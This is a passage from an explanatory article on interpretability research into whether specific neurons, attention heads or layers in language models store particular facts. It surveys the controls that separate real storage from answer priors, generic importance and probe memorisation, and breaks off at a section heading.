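# Controls needed before claiming that a model component stores a specific fact

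## What does it mean to say that a component stores a fact?

Knowledge localisation is the attempt to find where a particular piece of knowledge is located in a trained language model. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, and it learns many facts in the process. For example, given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "Seattle". Training adjusted the parameters (also called weights) until continuations like this one became likely, so the weights must contain the fact in some form. It is a separate question whether a few identifiable weights contain the fact or only the network as a whole does.

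Interpretability researchers have often claimed that a particular neuron or layer stores a particular fact. A component is any part of a model that can be measured or changed on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer's output at one token, or a direction in the space of activations. Claiming that a component stores a fact means that it holds the fact, rather than passing it on from elsewhere or simply promoting its answer. The evidence is usually that a small classifier can read the fact from the component's activity, that the component scores high on some measure of contribution, or that changing the component changes the answer. Each of these results can also come from a component that makes one answer, such as "Seattle", more likely whatever the question is about. Researchers therefore need a control, which is a comparison whose outcome depends on whether the component stores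 the fact or only promotes the answer.

### How a transformer gets from a prompt to an answer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which older papers call a feed-forward layer. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey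 of the field, write it as a sum. Slightly simplified, the stream at one token after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is what attention added in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is what the MLP added there. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each module.)

An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. In a model that writes from left to right, a head at a given token assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the given token's stream. Only attention heads let one token influence another. The model makes its prediction about the Space Needle at the token "downtown", whose stream initially contains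 no information about the Space Needle, so some head has to move that information there.

The MLP works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, and each neuron $i$ has two vectors that stay fixed once training ends, $k_i$ and $v_i$. With the constant terms left out, the MLP's output for an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches $k_i$. The function $f$ turns this match into the neuron's activation, in the simplest version by setting negative values to zero. The neuron then multiplies $v_i$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Many newer models compute the activation in a more complicated way, but the neuron still adds a multiple of the fixed vector $v_i$.

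After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final token with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logit of "Seattle" is also a sum (for a given normalisation), with one term for each head and each neuron. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much a neuron at the final token added directly to "Seattle". Storage claims draw much of their appeal from this calculation, but it doesn't show why the neuron activated. A neuron whose $v_i$ points towards "Seattle" raises that logit every time it activates, whatever the cause. Researchers often use a logit difference instead, subtracting the logit of a chosen rival such as "Boston" from that of the right answer. A component that raises all city names equally then scores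 zero, but one that favours "Seattle" in every context still gets a positive score.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The Space Needle example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object: (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

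The object can come from a parametric fact, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights, or from a contextual fact, which the model must read from the prompt. A model that completes "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" is using a parametric fact, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on prompts where the two kinds of fact conflict, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Here "Warsaw" is the parametric answer and "London" is the contextual one.

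A claim that a component stores Warsaw as Poland's capital is about weights, which are the same in every prompt. No weight holds the information that Poland's capital is London, so a storage claim about London has to be about an activation during this one run. Such a claim could be that the vector at some token records the link between Poland and London. In this case, the weights supply only the general mechanisms for reading and copying.

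We also can't tell from the answer alone which kind of fact the model had available. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, small models almost never gave the right author of a book when the prompt named a false one. But when asked the same questions without the false statement, the GPT-2 models, and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, named the right author 0% of the time, so they had no memory for the prompt to override. Wording also matters. In Qwen3-14B, replacing "Q: What is the capital of…? A:" with "Of course, the capital of… is" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points, even though the conflicting statement stayed the same. A component found with one of these wordings may have little to do with how the model answers the other.

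### Where storage claims came from

The idea that MLPs store things goes back to the formula above, which has nearly the form of a lookup table, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern in the text so far, and $v_i$ is the value that the table returns. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to passages about television shows, another to military text ending in "base" or "bases". Geva and colleagues also turned each $v_i$ into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the actual next word of the passage that activated the neuron most for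 up to 3.5% of neurons, against 0.0004% by chance. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero.

These memories mostly link a kind of text to the kind of word likely to follow it, which is different from storing a specific fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They also act in combination. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any of its neurons.

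Soon after, Dai, Dong and colleagues moved from patterns to facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They studied BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, and used an attribution score (a measure of how much a component contributed to an output) to pick out about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. Meng and colleagues then used causal tracing, which restores single activations in a run with a corrupted subject. They argued from the results that middle-layer MLPs recall a fact at the last token of the subject ("Needle") and that attention in higher layers copies it to the end of the prompt. They also used a method called ROME to rewrite facts by editing one such MLP.

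More recent work suggests that a model may not store each fact in a single place. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for a separate small set of heads and neurons for each fact in each question format, such as open question, multiple choice, or true or false. For facts about official languages in the model OLMo-2-7B, removing the set for one format lowered accuracy in that format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. The search rewarded this separation, so the result shows that separable sets exist but not how much the model relies on other components. However, the sets also worked on rewordings that the search had not used, and evidence from training also suggests separate storage. In 48% of the cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test in a related model, a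 fact was still not available in a new format by the point in training when a single shared store would have made it available. A claim such as "this neuron stores the official language of Peru" is therefore probably incomplete unless it specifies the question format.

### What else could explain a positive result

Suppose that an experiment links a component to the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. At least five explanations are open:

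- The component holds the fact. Something in it connects Ireland, and the question of its capital, to Dublin.
- It carries a fact that other components hold.
- It raises the answer prior, which is how strongly the model favours an answer when the question has the same form but the fact in question is absent or different.
- It matters for fluent text in general, so that interfering with it spoils most predictions, including this one.
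- The measuring tool supplied the information.

A component can carry a fact without storing it. If Meng and colleagues are right, the heads that copy "Seattle" to the end of the prompt are necessary for the answer but hold no facts about Seattle. Carrying and storing can be hard to tell apart, as a newer claim about single neurons shows. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one subject, such as Barack Obama, whatever the prompt asks about him. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the sign of such an "entity cell" impaired recall about its own subject, and left the model otherwise working, for 131 of 200 subjects. They then replaced the subject's name with the placeholder X, started from an average entity vector, and switched on the cell. The right answer appeared among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions,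 compared with 1.8% when they switched on another subject's cell. The 63.3% may be a little high because they chose the strength of the intervention separately for each subject. The effects were also weaker in the six other models. Still, the comparison with the wrong cell makes a raised answer prior an unlikely explanation. These results do not show that the Obama cell stores the name of Obama's spouse. The cell seems to signal to later layers who the question is about, and Yona and colleagues accordingly describe such cells as access points.

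The answer prior is easiest to see when one deletes the subject. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that when BERT is given "[X] is affiliated with the [Mask] religion" with a meaningless token in place of X, it puts up to 90% of its probability on "Christian". When asked about an actual Christian, the model will therefore appear to know the person's religion, and any component that helps produce that 90% will appear to be part of the knowledge.

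Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much of BERT's apparent knowledge was of this sort. They masked the subject ("[MASK] was born in [MASK]") and compared the model's answers with those it gave when it could see the subject. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They also built a test set in which no answer was more common than another. The five most frequent true answers to each type of question covered under 8% of cases, but the model's five most frequent answers made up 52% of its predictions. Its accuracy was 16%, against 30% on the standard set. In a test of where people worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" produced the right place 11% of the time, while "x was born in y" produced it 40% of the time, because the answers that the second prompt tends to produce for any subject happened to match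 those in the test.

BERT is small and old, and later models recall far more, but the prior still affects their answers. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 13B about invented people, for whom there was no fact to recall, and collected over 9,000 answers that stayed stable when they reworded the question. A Swedish-sounding name is enough to get the answer "Sweden". They also examined the 1,209 correctly answered prompts that Meng and colleagues used to reach their conclusions, and judged that 510 of the answers were probably based on cues like these.

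A layer that helps assemble word pieces into words has generic importance, so removing it will make the model worse at predicting "Dublin" and nearly everything else.

If a measuring tool has itself been trained, the answers it produces may come from the tool rather than the model. Some researchers optimise the wording of a question on example facts before using it to test a model. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) points out that they then have to make sure the answers come solely from the model, because the optimised prompt can also learn from its examples. The same worry applies to a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Barez and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the property itself, in which case its success shows at most that the fact can be computed from the activations.

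### What a storage claim should predict

A storage claim ties together a subject, a relation and an object, so the evidence for it should depend on all three. Take a component that supposedly stores the capital of Ireland, and silence it. The explanations that concern the model itself lead one to expect different results:

| If the component… | Rewordings of "The capital of Ireland is" | Same form, subject missing or different | Unrelated text |
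|---|---|---|---|
| holds the fact | "Dublin" becomes less likely | little change | little change |
| carries the fact | "Dublin" becomes less likely | other answers that it carries become less likely | little change, unless it carries other things |
| raises the answer prior | "Dublin" becomes less likely | "Dublin" becomes less likely here too | little change |
| matters for fluent text | "Dublin" becomes less likely | right answers in general become less likely | predictions get worse |

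The column for Ireland is the same all the way down, and it is the one that a simple experiment reports. What separates the explanations is the comparison with the other columns. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, expresses the comparison as a subtraction:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

$\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of an intervention that should work through the variable of interest, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of a null, which is a matched intervention built by the same procedure but without the identity of that variable. A simpler version compares the effect of the same intervention on the target fact and on other matched cases. For example, suppose that silencing the component lowers the logit of "Dublin" by 2.0 after "The capital of Ireland is" and by 1.7 when the sentence names no country. Then only 0.3 of the 2.0 drop is specific to Ireland.

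This subtraction controls for the answer prior and generic importance. It is less effective at ruling out carriers, because a head that carried only facts about Ireland would pass. To tell whether a component holds the fact or carries it, we have to look at its input. A component that holds the fact can receive a stream that identifies Ireland but does not yet contain Dublin, and produce an output that does, whereas a carrier's input already contains Dublin. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the middle MLPs hold facts in this sense, taking in an encoding of the subject and outputting its remembered properties. The test is hard to apply because many components may each supply part of the answer, and the input may already partly encode Dublin.

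If an activation stores a contextual fact, what it stores should change with the prompt, even though the weights stay the same. For example, if the activation at some token records that Poland's capital is London, rewriting the prompt to say Madrid should change what that activation records.

### Present, attributed, changeable, used

Much of the confusion over storage comes from conflating different properties of a component. In a study of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a hint that had swayed that answer, Eftekharizadeh lists four properties that do not imply each other: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

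A fact is present in a component if one can read it from the component's activations. This is a weak criterion. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, so the stream can contain information that no later component uses.

A component is attributed if some score assigns it a large share of the output. It could have a large share because it makes capital cities in general more likely, or because it keeps the sentence grammatical, without storing the specific fact.

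A component is changeable (Eftekharizadeh's "perturbable") if altering it changes the answer. Because networks are sensitive to interference, copying in an activation from an unrelated run can shift the output regardless of what that activation represents. Such a shift shows that the component affects the output, but not what the component contains.

The model uses the fact if its own computation of the answer depends on which fact the component contains, so that putting a different fact there would change the answer correspondingly. A storage claim about an answer the model actually gave requires both that the model used the fact in this sense and that the fact originated in the component.

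A model can use a fact that fails the usual tests for being present, attributed or changeable, so the four do not form a hierarchy. A model may hold two copies of a fact, or have a second route to the answer, in which case removing one copy changes nothing even though the model was using it. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat unchanged performance as proof that information is unused. A linear probe can also miss a fact that the model encodes nonlinearly. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats passing a control as necessary but not sufficient for the claim, and failing it as support only for the verdict "not established" for that component and that intervention.

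## How can a component raise the right answer without holding the fact?

Some attention heads raise the logit of the right answer to a question without using any information about the question's subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found such heads when they studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". In their additive account of factual recall, several components add to the logit of "Italy" for different reasons. Most of them couldn't produce the answer alone, but their combined contributions make "Italy" the top prediction. A component can therefore contribute a lot to the answer without containing any information about the Colosseum.

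### Recall as a sum

Chughtai and colleagues drew up two lists of words for each prompt. One contains attributes of the subject, including those the prompt doesn't ask about, and the other contains words that fit the relation for any subject. If the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, the first list includes "Rome" and "Italy", and the second contains names of countries, including "Italy". The researchers then calculated how much each head at the last token added directly to the logit of each word. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, they could also divide each contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

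The ratio between these parts determines a head's type. In a relation head, the relation's tokens contribute more than 10 times as much to the right answer as the subject's tokens, averaged over prompts with the same relation. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than 10 times as much as the relation's. The remaining heads are mixed. Chughtai and colleagues concede that these boundaries are "somewhat arbitrary".

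A relation head for capitals promotes many cities at once. It promotes some more than others, but by amounts that hardly change with the country in the prompt. A subject head attends to the subject and promotes its attributes, including ones that don't fit the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promotes "basketball". Traces of both patterns appear in the model's ranking of possible next words. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

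The MLPs at the last token of the prompt act much like relation heads. Their combined output promotes many answers that fit the relation, and it promotes the right one less than others. This is compatible with the work of Meng and colleagues, who located recall in MLPs at the last token of the subject. Chughtai and colleagues accept that those MLPs add facts about the subject to its residual stream, and they study how later components use those facts.

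The ratio alone can't prove that a relation head ignores the subject. Attention in earlier layers copies some information about the subject to the relation's tokens, so a contribution from the word "country" could still depend on "Colosseum". The better evidence is that the head's output stays nearly the same when the subject changes. Chughtai and colleagues also patched the top few relation heads, replacing their activations with those from another run, and performance did not fall on average.

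These findings rest on 106 handwritten prompts covering 10 relations, and only on prompts where the right answer was already among the model's top ten. The same three types of head appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. However, preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject as models grow. All of these models are small by current standards, so the division between heads may be less clean in newer ones. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models work this way because adding up several simple circuits is easier than doing one exact lookup. Promoting some wrong answers does little harm as long as the right one ends up with a clear lead.

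### A relation head that appears to store "Rome"

The following logits are invented. Suppose that a model completes "Italy has the capital city of" and that only three sources contribute to the candidates:

| Source | "Rome" | "Madrid" | "Italian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Subject head | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| MLPs at the last token | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

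The model answers "Rome", and there is plenty of evidence to support the claim that the relation head stores this fact. The head contributes more to "Rome" than any other source does, and it promotes "Rome" more than any other word. If the head is silenced and the other sources stay the same, "Rome" drops to 2.6 while "Italian" stays at 2.8, so the model gets the question wrong.

If we replace Italy with Spain, the relation head again adds 2.4 to "Rome" and 2.1 to "Madrid", because it doesn't depend on the subject. We assume the MLPs also behave as before. The subject head now adds 1.6 to "Madrid" and 2.8 to "Spanish". "Madrid" gets the highest total, 4.9, compared with 3.4 for "Rome". Silencing the relation head lowers "Rome" by 2.4 here too, so the head's specificity for Italy is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Copying its activation from the Spain prompt into the Italy prompt would change nothing, although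 silencing the head changes the answer.

The subject head passes the same comparison with a specificity of 1.6, so its contribution to "Rome" depends on Italy. But the head may not hold the fact itself, because it reads from the residual stream at "Italy", where earlier MLPs may already have put the information.

A logit difference would also have shown that the relation head doesn't hold the fact. Subtracting "Madrid" from "Rome" leaves the head with a score of only 0.3 in both prompts. But the subtraction also hides the head's role in the answer, and without the head the model would have answered "Italian". Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Researchers had measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", which isolates how the model chooses between the names but leaves out how it arrives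 at a name at all. That omission is mostly helpful for testing whether a component stores a particular fact, but not for fully explaining the answer.

The relation head in the example distinguishes capitals from other words, so it might store the fact that Rome is a capital, but it lacks the link between Rome and Italy.

### Many standard prompts may not test recall

If some components promote "Rome" for any country, then a model will sometimes give the right answer without recalling anything. Saynova and colleagues, whose work with invented people appeared earlier, developed a method called PRISM to separate such cases from real recall. It sorts a model's completions into four prediction scenarios. The examples here come from GPT-2 XL:

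| Scenario | What qualifies a completion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | The prompt doesn't call for a fact | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | The answer has the right type but appears for only one wording, and the subject is obscure | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" |
| Heuristics recall | The answer is stable across wordings, the subject is invented, and one kind of cue can explain the answer | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
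| Exact fact recall | The answer is stable and correct, the subject is well known, and the filters detect no cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

An answer counts as stable if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. Saynova and colleagues used the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 to estimate whether the model could have memorised a fact, with 1,000 views as the dividing line.

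Three filters look for cues that could produce an answer without the fact. The first checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, as when the model gives "Hell" as the origin of "Olre Hellspirit". The second prompts the model for a city or country where the name is common, and flags the answer if it is among the top ten responses. The third checks the answer prior directly by replacing the subject with a word such as "He", "She" or "It" and again looking for the answer in the top ten.

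These filters cast doubt on 510 of the 1,209 prompts that Meng and colleagues used. Of the 510, 335 had a cue in the prompt's wording, 155 had one in the name, and 20 had both. Separately, about 365 of the 1,209 prompts concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably never memorised the fact. The two groups share 172 prompts, so roughly 700 prompts are doubtful for at least one of these reasons.

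That number could be too high or too low. The filters show only that a shortcut was available. A model may recall that someone was born in London and also rank "London" highly after "He was born in". The filters also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 stable answers about invented subjects where the filters detected no cue, including "philosophy" as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer". This set of prompts can't reveal guesswork either, because it has only one wording per fact.

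The mixture matters because the scenarios produce different results under causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' method for locating recall. Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 completions from each scenario in GPT-2 XL. For exact recall, the effect peaked clearly in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, where Meng and colleagues had found it. For generic text and guesswork, the important states were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics, no position stood out, although the last token of the subject mattered more than it did for generic text. Results from two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

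An average over roughly equal numbers of completions from exact recall, heuristics and guesswork again showed the peak in the middle layers, even though two-thirds of the completions came from scenarios that don't show it on their own. So a peak in an average over correct answers doesn't establish that the model recalled any particular one of them.

These results support Meng and colleagues' hypothesis about real recall, but for a narrower set of prompts. However, the exact-recall prompts have well-known subjects and the heuristic ones have invented subjects, so part of the peak could come from the model recognising a name. That is closer to what Yona and colleagues' entity cells do than to storing a birthplace. Saynova and colleagues also note that their results vary with the probability the model assigned to its answer.

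A second method gave similar results. When Saynova and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Heuristic answers showed no such drop. Saynova and colleagues suggest that late MLPs at the last token produce the heuristic answers and raise the probability of the guesses. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that MLPs at that position promote many words of the right type.

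Causal tracing might help sort individual prompts. A small classifier given only the tracing results for a completion picked the right scenario 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Neurons that score highly for almost every fact

A component can also get a high attribution score for a fact without promoting the answer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. Balogh identified 27 of the MLP's 3,072 neurons as having general functions, based on when they activate and which words they promote. Five nearly always activate together and push the prediction towards very common tokens such as "the", "in" and the comma. Others suppress unsuitable candidates or respond to paragraph boundaries.

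Balogh then applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in this layer for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of these 20 neurons came from the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. The answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold, so these eight neurons can't be specific to any one of the facts.

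Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, when it should have fallen if they stored the answer. Balogh argues that these neurons push towards function words, so removing them leaves more probability for the answer that attention has already supplied. Removing attention heads lowered the right answer's probability by 1.4 points. Of the explanations in the previous section, generic importance seems to fit these results better than a raised answer prior. The neurons score highly because changing them shifts most predictions.

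To test whether the layer's remaining neurons could supply facts, Balogh added up their contributions on 160 factual prompts, starting with the largest. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of those had few plausible completions, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". For a prompt about France with the answer "Paris", the right answer never ranked higher than 6,092.

These findings cover only the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh found no comparable group of neurons in any of the other 11 layers, and plausibly suggests that this is because the residual stream already contains a strong set of candidates by the last layer, so the main remaining task is to correct that set. In middle layers, the right answer doesn't yet rank highly, so promoting it would be more useful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the layers where Meng and colleagues place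 recall. They also don't settle whether Dai and colleagues' neurons in BERT store facts, which Balogh leaves open.

### Distributed facts, readable neurons

Balogh considers the layer's other 3,040 or so neurons too entangled to read one by one. Several recent studies of larger models give more reason for optimism about neurons. Because single neurons seemed uninterpretable, many researchers had turned to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to split activations into simpler parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with these features and found that MLP neurons are just as sparse a basis for describing what a model computes.

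Shone and Dunlap (2026) apply this optimism to facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier work mostly described a neuron by the text that activates it. They also look at what the neuron adds to the model's output, and they test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

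One example is a neuron in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It pushes the output toward "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activations look confusing because password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of the activations doesn't mention John at all.

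Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

This contradicts Balogh less than it seems to, because the models differ greatly in size and age, and Balogh studied a single layer that may have an unusual function. The two studies also agree that a neuron with a large effect on a factual answer may have the same effect on answers to quite different questions.

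Being able to read the neurons behind an answer may not show that they store the fact. Under the additive account, the components behind an answer should concern related concepts even if they hold no specific fact. For example, a component that promotes names of countries is equally related to the facts that the Colosseum is in Italy and that the Eiffel Tower is in France. A useful control would compare the neurons behind these two answers. If both sets consist of neurons for landmarks, countries and Europe, we can read every neuron and still not tell which fact the model was recalling. To read the fact itself, we would need to find something in the set that links the Colosseum to Italy, or at least a combination of neurons that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Eiffel Tower.

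The same distinction applies to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some had several, such as a "Colorado neuron" with a rare second role related to tornadoes. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

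These results make it more credible that we can say what a given neuron does, but a neuron can have one clear role without holding a fact. A neuron that only promoted "Colorado" would have a short, accurate description, and it would contribute to answers about Denver, Aspen and many other places. Tigges and colleagues accordingly describe neurons by their computational functions. A function such as "promotes Colorado when the context concerns a place there" comes closer to containing facts, because something has to determine which places are in Colorado. The neuron could determine this itself or receive the information from earlier layers.

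In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks, and that researchers misread the evidence against this. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the sparsity figures in the study by Tigges and colleagues come from only one model. In that study, zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network examined raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

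Those neurons support the model's predictions in general, so we can't use the figures to work out how many it needs for one fact. Still, given these figures, a large model may be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are easy to interpret. A researcher who searches hundreds of thousands of active neurons for ones related to a fact will probably find some, whether or not those neurons store it.

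### Is a shared neuron part of a fact's storage?

The "John" neuron doesn't by itself store the fact that a password cracker is named John the Ripper. Silencing it should also make "John" less likely in the prompt about the Gospel, so the neuron would do badly on a specificity test that used the Gospel as the comparison. But it could still be part of how the model stores the fact, just as the letter J is part of the written name "John" even though it also appears in "Jupiter".

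If storage works like this, testing one neuron at a time can't detect it. The test has to silence the whole set of neurons that supposedly holds the fact, and this should damage that fact much more than other facts that share some of those neurons. Elhelo and colleagues' sets of heads and neurons come closer to this standard than any single neuron, since removing one set left other facts in the same question format mostly intact.

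In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction one adds to a model's activations to push its output a certain way. The context determines when the neuron adds its vector, and how strongly. The "John" neuron's vector contains nothing about passwords or Gospels. If the neuron holds part of either fact, that part must be in the connection between its input weights, which determine when it activates, and its output.

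As in the Dublin example, whether the neuron holds either fact depends on its input. If the input already favours "John" in both prompts, the neuron only amplifies an answer that other components found. But if the input contains only "password-cracking program" in one prompt and "author of the fourth Gospel" in the other, with nothing yet that favours "John" over "Luke", the neuron's own weights connect each description to the name, and it holds part of each fact. Seeing the neuron add "John" in both prompts doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

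## When a probe reads a fact from an activation, is the fact in the model or in the probe?

To tell whether the "John" neuron holds part of a fact, we need to know whether its input already favours "John". The usual tool for reading what an activation contains is a probe, which is a small trained classifier. However, a probe's correct answers may come from its own training instead of from the activation.

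### How a probe can succeed by memorising

To train a probe, researchers run many texts through a model, record the activation $h$ at a chosen point, and pair each activation with the correct label. They adjust only the probe's weights to predict the labels. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives each label a probability based on weighted sums of the activation's entries. An MLP probe adds one or more layers of neurons between the activation and the output, so it can combine the entries nonlinearly. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new examples.

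Suppose we train a probe to predict capitals from activations at country names. If we test it on new sentences about the same countries, the probe only has to identify the country as Ireland and output Dublin, the label it learned for Ireland in training. In that case the link between Ireland and Dublin is in the probe's weights, and the model has supplied only the identity of the country, which was already in the prompt.

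Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model built on a recurrent network instead of a transformer.

For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the same overall frequencies as the real tags. Every occurrence of the word then received that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew the tag for conjunctions, it counted as a conjunction everywhere. They then trained a fresh probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels. ELMo can't have encoded the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity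 compares the two results:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP can also learn nearly any arbitrary assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised the real tags, though this doesn't show that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

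The probes' errors suggest that the large MLP partly computed the tags itself. It often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun".

The same probe design can have different selectivity in different experiments. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) also used an MLP with one hidden layer, this time on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy was 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, a selectivity of 33 points. However, the study used only 17 tags and trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real task had needed. Random labels usually take longer to learn, so part of the gap could exist because the control probe had not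 finished memorising them.

### Control accuracy also depends on the model

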